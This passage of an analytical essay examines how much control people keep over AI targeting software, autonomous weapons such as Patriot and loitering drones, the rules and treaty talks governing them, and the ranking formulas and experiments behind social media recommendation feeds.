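Faster targeting can also increase the number of wrong attacks even if it makes each one less likely to be wrong. Without the software, an army might attack 100 targets and get 20 wrong. With the software and the 60 percent reviewer, it would attack 850 targets and get 40 wrong. The error rate would fall from 20 percent to under 5 percent, but the number of wrong attacks would double. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on what the additional attacks achieve. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that militaries use these systems mainly to generate as many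 valuable targets as possible, and that leaders have confused the speed and scale of attacks with victory.

### The case for the software

People also make serious mistakes without AI, sometimes by ignoring a machine. In 1988 the crew of the warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. By Kahn and colleagues' account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Telling reviewers to be more suspicious of software would not have saved that airliner, but it might have helped in 2003, when errors in the automated identification system of Patriot missile batteries contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute those accidents partly to an established practice of leaving the system on its automated settings.

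The comparison with unaided people therefore has to be specific. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites Pentagon data showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, the software's rate fell below 30 percent. An analyst who deferred to it on that task would have made more mistakes. But the figures date from 2024 or earlier, and they don't measure how well people and software perform together or how well today's software performs.

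Minab is also an argument for better software. People misclassified the school before Maven was involved, and a targeting cell using the same database without Maven could have made the same mistake. A program could compare the date of a record with the date of the latest image, or search unconnected systems for a note like the analyst's. It could do this for every target, which tired people would not. Staff at Central Command apparently thought they already had such a check.

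Software can also give reviewers more time by doing the routine work and leaving the doubtful cases to them. But if the military uses that time to attack more targets, or cuts the staff who would have done the checking, each target may get less human attention than before.

### What the approving officer controls

Formally, an approving officer has more power over the outcome than a remote assistant, because the attack cannot go ahead without the officer's approval. The officer has much less control over the goal, because commanders decide which people and objects count as targets, how confident the software must be and how much harm to civilians they will accept. The officer sees the proposal and whatever evidence the system attaches to it, but may not see how old that evidence is or what contradicts it.

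To judge a proposed target before a strike, a reviewer needs enough time and a source independent of the record behind the proposal. Some of Lavender's reviewers said they lacked the time and did not examine the raw intelligence. We don't know how long anyone spent on the Minab target, but a reviewer with only the outdated record would have lacked an independent source however long they took. An officer who merely confirms what the software proposes, which Wagner would call quasi-automation, has the authority to reject a target but lacks the information to know when to do so.

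The officer can refuse a single target, but withdrawing the software is a commander's decision. An army that has replaced 2,000 targeting staff with 20 would then have to give up most of its attacks until it found and trained more people. The commander could instead keep the software and limit its proposals to the number that reviewers can properly check. This would lose some of the speed for which the military adopted the software, but it would not require rebuilding the targeting staff first.

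## Weapons that act within limits set in advance

An officer who approves targets decides on each attack shortly before it happens. With weapons that select their own targets, the last human decision comes earlier, when a commander limits what the weapon may attack, where and for how long. The commander's control depends on how well those limits suit the situation when the weapon strikes.

### How limits carry a commander's intention

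Israel's Harpy is a small drone that circles over an area for hours and dives onto enemy radars. A commander who wants to destroy air defences before a raid can specify which radar signals such a weapon may attack, where it may search and when it must stop.

The target type replaces a judgement about each object with a description that a sensor can check. Under the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, a weapon is semi-autonomous if it attacks only a particular formation of enemy tanks that an operator has picked out. A weapon that attacks any tank of a given model is autonomous, because the model is too general a description to count as an operator's selection.

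Limiting the area lets commanders use what they know about a place, and it reduces the number of things the weapon could misidentify as a target. Suppose the sensor would misidentify one civilian vehicle per 10 square kilometres as a tank. An area of 2 km by 2 km would contain 0.4 such vehicles on average, and an area of 20 km by 20 km would contain 40.

A time limit keeps the commander's knowledge from becoming too outdated. If the chance of an important change is 1 percent each hour, it is about 9 percent over nine hours and just over 50 percent over three days. The directive requires a weapon to complete an attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off or get further input from the operator.

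These limits fail when something changes that nobody specified or that the sensor cannot measure. A ceasefire may begin, allied troops may enter the target area, or the enemy may move a radar next to a hospital. The weapon still works as designed, although anyone watching would call it off. Enemies who work out the limits can also exploit them. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned the US defence secretary that adversaries might manipulate hastily fielded weapons into causing friendly fire or civilian deaths, so that host countries would restrict American bases.

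### When the veto window is too short

A veto can make up for poor limits if the operator has time to use it. Suppose a ship's radar detects an incoming missile 25 km away. The defensive system takes 10 seconds to classify the missile and must fire before it comes within 5 km. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers the 20 km in between in 67 seconds, which leaves the operator 57 seconds to veto. At 900 metres a second, the operator has 12 seconds, or three seconds per missile if four arrive together.

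Patriot, an American air-defence system, tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, and its software classifies them by features such as speed and flight path. In semi-automatic mode, an operator has to approve each launch. In automatic mode, the system fires at whatever it classifies as a threat unless an operator stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft.

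The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's 2004 summary of its inquiry, the software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars and so threatened the battery. The battery's crew sent an electronic challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but the Tornado's equipment did not reply, probably because of a fault. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not easily compare what they saw with the wider air picture. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

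The inquiry found that the software's criteria for this type of missile were too broad for the threat in Iraq, and that the crew's training had concentrated on recognising generic threats instead of spotting false alarms. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But waiting could have killed them if the missile had been real, and their screens showed little that would help them determine whether it was.

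On 2 April, another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing its pilot. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who helped write the original Directive 3000.09, describes the sequence in *Army of None* (2018). After the Tornado accident, Patriot units kept their launchers on standby to prevent another mistake. When the screens showed a ballistic missile that did not exist, an officer ordered the launchers made ready. The officer meant this as preparation, but the battery was in automatic mode, so readying the launchers removed the last obstacle to firing.

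In 2005, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance. It found that the system operated largely automatically and that crews had learned to trust the software, an approach suited to heavy missile attacks. In Iraq, however, Patriot engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft, which is about one per 20,000 sorties but nearly a fifth of its roughly eleven engagements. Its limits had been set in the expectation of many missiles and few friendly aircraft, the opposite of conditions in the war. The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control.

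The two accidents call for different remedies. The crew that shot down the Tornado had approved the launch, so requiring approval would not have saved the aircraft, though better information might have. An approval step could have saved the F/A-18, because the officer had not yet decided to fire.

### Guidance after the link fails

Jamming has made another kind of autonomy common in Ukraine. An operator steers a small attack drone by video, but the radio link often fails near the target, where jamming is strongest. With autonomous final guidance, the operator marks a target on the screen while the link still works. Software then tracks the target in the video and steers the drone for the rest of the flight.

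Directive 3000.09 classes such a drone as semi-autonomous because a person chose the target. The operator may be unable to call it off once the link has failed, but not much can change in the 18 seconds that a drone flying at 100 km/h takes to cover the last 500 metres.

It is unclear how many drones in Ukraine choose their own targets. Edwards (2026) cautions in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* that AI-assisted weapons used there and in the Middle East are not necessarily fully autonomous. Wreckage and video rarely show whether an operator or the software chose the target, and manufacturers have a commercial reason to exaggerate how autonomous their drones are.

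The same hardware can often operate autonomously or semi-autonomously. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, notes that the US military fields some weapons as semi-autonomous only because of policy, although they are capable of acting alone. The military could therefore make them autonomous by changing an instruction. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes a wider definition that would count target-selection software as a weapon system in its own right. That would bring programs like Maven under the weapons rules even when a person approves every strike.

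### Three sets of rules

Directive 3000.09 requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require anyone to approve each attack. When the Pentagon revised the directive in 2023, Michael Horowitz, the official in charge and a co-author of the aircraft-identification experiments, told reporters that it did not prohibit any particular weapon system (Breaking Defense, 2023).

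The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, based on proposals it set out in 2021. A United Nations expert group has been working on a draft text since 2024 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers.

| | Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Red Cross position | Expert group's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
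| Human role | "Appropriate levels" of judgement | Enough control to predict and limit the effects | "Context-appropriate" judgement and control |
| Bans | None by type of weapon | Unpredictable weapons and those that target people | Weapons that cannot comply with the law of war |
| Target, time and area | Must match the commander's intentions | Strict limits, and use only away from civilians | Limits where the law of war requires them |
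| Legal force | Pentagon policy | Proposed treaty | Undecided |

The case for a flexible word like "appropriate" is that the right amount of human judgement varies. A ship under missile attack and an aircraft searching a town for vehicles should not have the same rule. But the military decides for itself what is appropriate. The directive partly makes up for this by requiring three senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before use. Before each approval, they check such things as testing plans, time limits and the controls for switching the weapon off.

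Some weapons do not need this senior review, including supervised systems that defend bases and crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, if they target equipment and not people. The exemption makes sense because these weapons are old and widely understood, but it covers the role Patriot was serving in when it shot down the two aircraft in 2003. Designers still have to test exempt weapons and give operators a way to stop them. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the review for other weapons in cases of urgent military need.

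On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year after that, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*. The deadline fell on 3 September. Gallego objected that the memorandum's aim of removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" could weaken testing. A yearly review could help keep the rules current as the software changes, but limits constrain a department only weakly if it can rewrite them in three months.

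Some senators want to put the standard into law. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a defence bill that would require "appropriate levels of human judgment". NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points out that the bill does not explain what that judgement would involve. The bill would also require the Pentagon to report incidents with autonomous weapons to Congress. This duty might achieve more than the standard, because nobody outside the military can assess the limits on these weapons without knowing when those limits have failed.

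### The treaty talks

The members of the convention met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide whether to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. In September 2025, 42 countries had called the expert group's draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 did, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

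The UN talks on autonomous weapons ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate for a binding treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an international instrument. Governments will decide only after that whether it should be binding.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the countries in favour of a treaty. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 supporting states at the conference. Its headline, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, slightly overstates the support, because JURIST describes the count as including states that were only open to negotiating one. The United States, Russia and Israel were opposed, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules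 within two years* (2026). The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so a few countries could block a mandate however many supported it.

Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons, and its procedural objections forced some formal meetings to be cancelled. The United States had proposed five more years of work on a non-binding text, arguing that governments could adopt and update one faster than a treaty, and that a treaty would bind only the countries that ratified it. Both points have some merit, since the technology changes quickly and the main arms producers might well not ratify a treaty. But any country could ignore a non-binding text, including those that had agreed to it.

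Some observers want to negotiate outside the convention, where no single country could block a text. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel landmines did this in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined the resulting treaty, although most other countries did.

Presidents Trump and Xi also discussed military AI in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that neither side's written statements included this agreement. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that China's account of the talks contained a broader promise to keep AI "always under human control". In 2024, by contrast, the White House published a statement that President Biden and Xi had affirmed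 human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Even a written version of Bessent's sentence would not have settled the main question of whether a person must approve each strike or could just set the limits a week earlier, because "involved" could describe either.

### Should the supplier or the state set the limits?

Armies increasingly buy the software inside their weapons from companies that have their own views about its use. The US military used Anthropic's Claude model inside Maven, and Anthropic asked the Pentagon to guarantee that it would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted suppliers to accept any lawful use, so it refused the restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which shuts a company out of defence work.

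Anthropic's best argument is that it knows its product. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February 2026 that current models were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons. A supplier that does not disclose known weaknesses makes it harder for the weapon's users to meet Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition. The state's own limits could also change at short notice, as the order to rewrite Directive 3000.09 showed.

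The government replied that the military, not a private company, should decide how to use lawful weapons. Voters can remove a government but not a company's board. A commander also needs to know that software will keep working throughout an operation, and different suppliers could impose conflicting rules. The June memorandum bars companies from disabling models that the military has deployed (Constantin, 2026, *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands*). *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (Freedberg, 2026) presents the memorandum as a response to the dispute.

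In August 2026, a federal court in California found that one of the Pentagon's designations was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, an appeals court voted two to one to uphold another, made under a different law. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

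Neither court had to decide who ought to set limits on weapons. The government's argument is strongest against a supplier that could change or switch off a model during a war, because the supplier would then share control of the operation without being accountable for it. The argument is much weaker against a supplier that refuses beforehand to sell a model for a purpose it considers unsafe, since the military can look for another supplier. Anthropic's limits would also have left a large gap, because software that proposes targets for an officer to approve is not an autonomous weapon, even if the officer spends very little time on each target.

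### Speed, precision and dignity

One argument for autonomous weapons is that human decisions can be too slow. This is convincing for missile defence, where the people the weapon protects may die if it waits for approval. It applies less often to attacks, since the attacker usually chooses when to begin. An exception is an attack on a mobile launcher that fires and drives away within minutes. Commanders may also hand over decisions because they fear that an enemy will do so first, which a later section examines.

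In its working paper for the Geneva conference, quoted by Edwards, the United States also argued that autonomous functions can "reduce the risks to civilians as compared to weapons without such capabilities". That is plausible for final guidance, because with it a jammed drone that would otherwise have crashed into a house may hit the tank its operator chose. But it doesn't follow that software chooses targets well. The missiles that hit the school in Minab seem to have struck where their operators aimed them. To show that a weapon searching an area is safer for civilians, a military would have to publish how often the weapon picks the wrong target and how often people do in the same conditions.

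Other critics would object to autonomous weapons even if better software led them to make fewer mistakes than people. In their view, killing someone because a sensor matched a pattern denies that person's dignity, since nobody considered whether this particular person should die. This objection explains why the Red Cross and the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, want to ban autonomous weapons that target people but only regulate many of the others.

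One objection to the dignity argument is that ordinary war offers little dignity either. An artillery crew may never see the people it kills, and a mine kills whoever steps on it. Defenders can answer that the crew's commander at least judged that a particular place was worth attacking at a particular time, and that many countries banned anti-personnel mines for related reasons. But if dignity requires someone to consider the victim, the argument also applies to some attacks that humans approve. The Lavender reviewers who described spending 20 seconds on a name gave that person little consideration.

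### What the commander controls

How much control a commander has differs between the weapons discussed here. The table assumes that each one works as designed.

| Can the commander... | Air-defence battery in automatic mode | Drone locked onto a chosen target | Weapon searching an area for hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| set the goal? | Yes, as a class of threats | Yes, as one target | Yes, as a class of targets |
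| see what happens? | Symbols on a screen | Until the link fails | Only if it sends back pictures |
| judge it in time? | Often not; there may be a minute or less | Yes, before locking on | Before launch, and later only with a link |
| change the outcome? | Only by a quick veto | Usually not after the link fails | Only with a link |
| withdraw at a bearable cost? | Not during a missile attack | Yes, before locking on | Yes, before launch |

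The commander sets the goal in all three cases, whereas the officer approving Maven's targets usually does not. Wood thinks this can amount to real control if the commander understands the weapon well enough. The locked-on drone comes closest to real control, because a person looked at the target a few seconds before impact. An area-searching weapon gives the commander plenty of time to think before launch, but it may strike hours after the decision. A shorter time limit or a smaller search area reduces the risk from this delay, but also means the weapon misses some targets.

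The battery's commander has fewer options, because the enemy decides how fast the incoming missile flies and when it arrives. Most of the useful decisions come before the attack, such as how narrowly to define a threat, whether to use automatic mode when many friendly aircraft are in the air, and whether to operate a battery that cannot yet communicate with neighbouring batteries.

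## Who steers a recommendation feed

Social media companies steer feeds almost entirely by choosing the proxy objective that the software maximises. They need a proxy because software can count replies and seconds of viewing but cannot measure whether people were glad to have read something. Companies choose the objective in advance, as the commander of an air-defence battery does when deciding what it may shoot at. But the battery's crew can sometimes stop a launch, while nobody at a social media company has a chance to veto an individual user's feed.

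### How a score puts posts in order

The main feed of X (formerly Twitter) ranks posts by a weighted sum of predicted responses, as recommenders usually do. X (2026) gives the formula in the notes to its published code:

score = Σ (weight × probability of action)

The actions include liking, replying, sharing, following or blocking the author, and reporting the post. The weights are positive for actions the company wants and negative for those that suggest annoyance.

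In August 2026 X published the weights themselves. The Russian trade-press article *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) lists 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the link, −43.2 for pressing "not interested" and −234 for a report. Each weight multiplies the probability that a particular viewer will take that action, not the number of people who have already taken it. X added a note explaining this after some users concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are on average more than a thousand times rarer than likes, so they would hardly affect the score without a very large weight.

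The table applies three of these weights to two posts competing for the same user's attention. The probabilities are invented.

| | Weight | Friend's holiday photos | Political insult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a like | 0.5 | 10% | 4% |
| Probability of a reply | 5 | 0.5% | 3% |
| Probability of "not interested" | −43.2 | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Score | | 0.032 | 0.084 |
| Score if a reply counts 2 | | 0.017 | −0.006 |

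The insult scores 0.5 × 0.04 + 5 × 0.03 − 43.2 × 0.002 = 0.084, so it comes first. If the company cuts the weight of a reply from 5 to 2, the photos come first, and the order flips at about 2.9. The user's tastes and the model's predictions are the same with either weight, and nobody at the company has looked at either post.

Only the ratios between the weights matter, since doubling all of them would leave the order unchanged. A penalty can therefore weaken relative to other signals even as its own weight grows. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, an X user's AI-assisted log of the code releases, tracks the weight of "not interested" from −43.2 in August to −55.72 in December. X had also raised the weight of a like from 0.5 to 0.708, so the penalty fell from about 86 times the weight of a like to about 79 times.

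### What X's learned model replaced

In May 2026 X wrote that it had "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics" from its ranking. A hand-engineered feature is an input that engineers define, such as a reputation score for each author. X now uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots. It bases its predictions on what each user has liked, replied to and shared.

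X was describing the inputs to the predictions, and people still set rules for the feed, including the weights. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an AI-assisted reading of the published code, also found several hand-set adjustments applied after the sum. A post from an account the user doesn't follow loses a quarter of its score, and a second post by the same author keeps 62.5 percent of its score. One post from a small account can move up to about fifteenth place. The change was also smaller than it sounds, because Twitter's main ranking model was already a neural network in 2023.

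Engineers still directly control the system's goal, but they have lost some control over how the system reaches it. They could once remove an author's reputation from the inputs if they thought it counted for too much. They can still see that the new model predicts a reply, but it is much harder to find out why, and correcting the prediction may mean retraining the model.

Outsiders know less about what steers the feed. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) started from the finished feed in X's 2025 code and traced each decision back through a repository of about 615,000 lines. They found 13 points where the running system depended on models, services, lists or settings that X had not published. The parts that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect. The August 2026 release included the weights, which had been an important gap, but Mick found in December that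 one switch affecting the ranking was still missing. Outsiders also cannot confirm that X runs the code it published.

A recommendation feed can behave in ways that even the company running it does not expect. According to MediaPost's *X* (2026), X fixed a ranking fault in July 2026 that may have filled people's main feeds with posts from accounts they did not follow.

### Why the operator may not get what it wants

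Companies mostly infer what people want from how people behave. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a user who has considered preferences but often acts on impulse, and a platform that wants to make this user happy but can observe only the user's behaviour.

In a simplified model, impulse carries the user from each video to the next with probability p, so the average session lasts 1 / (1 − p) videos. If the platform switches to more compulsive videos and p rises from 0.9 to 0.95, the average session doubles from 10 videos to 20, even though the videos are no better. If watching each video leaves the user slightly less happy than going to bed would have, the longer session does twice the harm. The platform can observe only that people stay longer, which they would also do if they loved the videos.

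In the full model, engagement can rise steadily until users decide the platform is bad for them and quit. A company that relied on departures to detect a problem would therefore learn of it late. It could instead ask users what they want, but their answers are also imperfect evidence. They may say they want documentaries because they like to think of themselves as people who watch them.

People who post also respond to the weights. If replies raise a post's score, some authors will write posts to provoke replies, and a high reply count becomes a weaker sign that readers found the post worthwhile. X has been trying to counter this. According to Mick, it introduced labels in November 2026 for posts that seem to fish for replies, shares or clicks. X describes the reply label as preventing predicted replies from counting towards a post's rank, but the missing switch makes it impossible to tell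 from the code whether this rule is in force. Authors who want attention will probably look for bait that the labels miss.

A feed may also change the preferences it is supposed to serve. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll and colleagues, 2022) simulated users whose tastes depended partly on what a recommender had shown them. In one test, a recommender trained only for engagement scored 7.49 by users' final preferences but −0.08 by their initial ones. When the researchers penalised it for shifting preferences, it scored 5.28 by the final preferences and 6.21 by the initial ones.

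The simulated users, if asked at the end, would have preferred the recommender that had changed them, so user satisfaction cannot settle whether the change was good. A rule against all change cannot settle it either, because people reasonably come to like things they once knew nothing about, and the rule would count against a feed that led someone to love jazz. Carroll and colleagues partly allow for this by also judging the recommender by the preferences users would have developed with a random feed.

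The simulation shows that training a system for engagement can reward it for shifting people's tastes, but it doesn't measure how much real feeds do this. The risk is greatest if a company trains its system to maximise engagement over weeks or months. X's formula predicts the response to one post at a time, so it gives the system no direct reward for changing what the user will like next month. The system could still change the user's tastes as a side effect.

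### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Facebook changed its news feed to favour what it called "meaningful social interactions". Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said people would see more posts from friends and family and fewer from publishers. He expected them to spend less time on Facebook but get more out of it.

Facebook counted meaningful interactions with a points system, which The Wall Street Journal described in 2021 using internal documents copied by Frances Haugen, a former employee. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without comment earned five, and a substantial comment earned 30. Facebook adjusted the points according to how closely the people were connected. A long, angry comment could therefore earn as many points as a long, affectionate one.

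Facebook's researchers found that misinformation and abusive or violent material were unusually common among reshared posts. Political parties in Europe also told the company that they had changed what they published. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had increased the share of its posts that were negative from 50 to 80 percent. Parties have a motive to blame Facebook for their own choices, so the estimate may be exaggerated, but professional campaigners probably did respond to a change that affected how many people they reached.

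Facebook staff proposed giving less weight to predicted chains of comments and reshares, and in 2020 the company did so for political and health posts. According to an internal message, Zuckerberg was unwilling to extend the change to other posts if it significantly reduced the company's measure of "meaningful social interactions". By then Facebook was protecting the measure, although this partly worked against the purpose for which the company had introduced it.

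Even changing a single weight in a feed's ranking formula can affect what users see. Facebook originally counted an angry-face reaction as much as five likes. The Washington Post reported in 2021 that Facebook cut the reaction's weight to zero in September 2020, and that users then saw less misinformation and graphic violence and were no less active.

Haugen chose which documents to copy, so they may be unrepresentative of the company. But they are evidence against the idea that Facebook had lost control of its feed. Its researchers noticed the problem, its engineers knew which weights to change, and the changes worked when the company made them. The delay came mainly from disagreement about how much engagement to give up. Twitter knew of this history when it published its own weights in 2023, which counted a reply 27 times as much as a like. Messing's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open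 Source Algorithm?* likened that emphasis on replies to Facebook's approach.

### What the buttons do

Some of a user's choices work as rules. X removes posts that come from blocked accounts or contain muted words before it ranks anything. Someone who mutes the name of a television series will still see posts that discuss the series without naming it, but they know what the rule removes.

Pressing "not interested" has a less certain effect. It gives the model evidence about which posts this user, and others who behave similarly, will reject. X then multiplies the new prediction by a weight that the user did not choose. In 2023, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* described the heavy weight on negative feedback as good news, because people could improve their feeds by spending a little time giving it. It added that clearer controls would be much better.

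Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, tested such buttons on YouTube in 2022. Nearly 23,000 volunteers installed a browser extension that let them reject a video. For each person, the extension sent YouTube one type of feedback or, in a control group, none. Mozilla then compared how often YouTube recommended similar videos afterwards. "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43 percent of the unwanted recommendations, removing a video from the watch history 29 percent, "dislike" 12 percent and "not interested" 11 percent. YouTube replied that it deliberately does not let these buttons block whole topics or points of view, because this could create echo chambers. That policy is defensible, but someone pressing "not interested" would have no reason to expect it.

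A 2024 audit by Alexander Liu, Siqi Wu and Paul Resnick was more favourable. It used automated accounts that watched many videos on one topic and then tried to remove that topic from their recommendations. Repeatedly pressing "not interested" removed 88 percent of the topic's recommendations from the home page, but no method had much effect on the recommendations shown beside a video. YouTube may have improved the button since Mozilla's test, but the methods also differed greatly. The automated accounts had one interest and kept pressing the button, whereas people have many interests and soon give up. In the same study, 44 percent of 300 American users surveyed did not know the button existed.

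The two audits together suggest that determined users can steer YouTube's home page fairly well, while ordinary use of the buttons has a modest effect. No comparable public test covers X's current system.

### Experiments with different feeds

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) asked Twitter users about posts from their own algorithmic and chronological feeds. Users did not prefer the algorithm's political posts to the chronological ones, which weakens one possible justification for ranking by engagement. Of the political posts that the algorithm chose, 62 percent expressed anger, compared with 52 percent in the chronological feed, and 46 percent expressed hostility towards a political out-group, compared with 38 percent. Users said such posts made them feel worse about the other side.

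The researchers also re-ranked the posts using another proxy, what users said they wanted. This reduced the anger and hostility but may have given people more posts they already agreed with.

Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a similar finding from a study of 715 X users. Researchers surveyed the users about 19 basic values and compared their algorithmic feed with the feed of accounts they followed. Posts that conflicted with a user's values were more likely to appear in the algorithmic feed. Almost any ranking would probably produce some difference, because users choose whom to follow and the algorithmic feed includes strangers. The comparison may therefore overstate the role of engagement.

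It is harder to establish whether these feeds change what people think. In the largest test, Andrew Guess and colleagues worked with Meta to give some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election. About 23,000 people took part on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram. Those with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, though on Facebook they saw fewer uncivil ones. The researchers found no significant effect on political polarisation or knowledge.

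Critics later pointed out that Facebook had introduced emergency measures against misinformation around the election. The ordinary feed in the experiment may therefore have been better than usual, and so a poor guide to how the algorithm behaves at other times.

Everyone in the Meta study had also already been using an algorithmic feed, which limits its findings. Ekaterina Zhuravskaya and colleagues addressed this in a 2023 experiment (summarised in Nature Asia's *Social sciences*, 2026). They randomly assigned 4,965 active US users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. People who had the algorithm switched on used X more, adopted more conservative policy priorities and were more likely to follow conservative activists. Switching the algorithm off had little effect on people's views or on whom they followed.

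The new follows may explain this, because somebody who discovers an activist through the algorithm and follows them will keep seeing the activist's posts in a chronological feed. Switching to that feed changes how X orders posts from the accounts a user follows, but doesn't undo the algorithm's influence on which accounts those are. The experiment also plausibly explains why Meta's study found so little. If the algorithm had already affected users, three months without it would not necessarily reverse that effect.

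In an experiment published in 2025, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues measured how posts expressing partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes affect people's feelings towards the opposing party. During the 2024 US presidential campaign, 1,256 X users installed a browser extension that used a language model to find such posts. For ten days, the extension moved the posts down in some participants' feeds and up in others'. On a scale from 0 to 100, seeing fewer of them made participants' feelings about 2 points warmer, and seeing more made them about 2 points colder. The researchers compared this to roughly three years of change in American opinion.

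Two points is a small shift for one person, and the experiment doesn't show how long it lasted. But reordering posts for a week and a half was enough to produce it. X did not take part in the study, so the experiment also shows that someone other than the platform can re-rank a feed. Stanford researchers have made a similar tool that sorts posts by the values users say they hold. They acknowledge that it could show people little beyond what already suits their tastes.

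### Articles 27 and 38

The EU's Digital Services Act gives users some legal rights over their feeds. Article 27 requires online platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommenders in plain language. If a platform offers several ways of ranking posts, it must let users choose between them directly and easily. Article 38 requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer at least one option that does not rely on profiling, the use of personal data to predict what someone will like. A chronological list of posts from followed accounts would qualify. Neither article limits what the main feed may be designed to maximise.

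Meta offered a non-profiled feed on Facebook and Instagram, but users who chose it got the profiled one back after closing and reopening the app, or sometimes just by visiting another section. The Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued. On 2 October 2025, four weeks before a national election, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to preserve Dutch users' choices and make the option easier to find. Fabbri (2026), in *Ineffective by design*, explains that the court thought making people choose repeatedly led to "choice fatigue" and infringed their autonomy.

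Meta told the court that the changes would take at least six to twelve months. It made them for most Dutch users on 6 January 2026, about three months after the ruling. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026) records that about 4 percent of users had to wait until mid-March while Meta fixed faults. The appeal court upheld the order and raised the maximum penalty from €5 million to €10 million. At €100,000 a day, Meta would have reached the original limit in 50 days, which the court considered too weak an incentive.

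On appeal, Meta no longer contested the finding that it had broken the law, though it said it still disagreed and would argue the point in separate proceedings. It has taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court. The ruling applies only in the Netherlands, so a Belgian user has no court order protecting the same choice.

According to EDRi's *Judge in the Bits of Freedom vs. Meta lawsuit*, an account from the campaigners' side, people who chose the non-profiled feed lost direct access to features such as private messages. The order left this drawback in place, and the appeal court did not rule on it because Bits of Freedom had not made it part of its claim. A platform could comply with the order and still discourage people from using the non-profiled feed by making it inconvenient.

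Nobody has published reliable figures for how many people use these feeds. In August 2025 the European Commission, which enforces the act against the largest platforms, was still looking for contractors to help measure how often users switch. A low number could mean that people like the personalised feed, or that they have never found the alternative. The Dutch order could help distinguish these explanations if Meta disclosed usage figures from before and after January 2026.

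In November 2026 the European Commission went further and challenged what a feed maximises. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the Commission says that the more a user interacts with one kind of video, the more TikTok recommends similar ones, including videos about sadness, isolation or body image. It thinks TikTok neither assessed nor reduced this risk properly. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reports that officials called this their first direct challenge to a major platform's engagement-based recommender.

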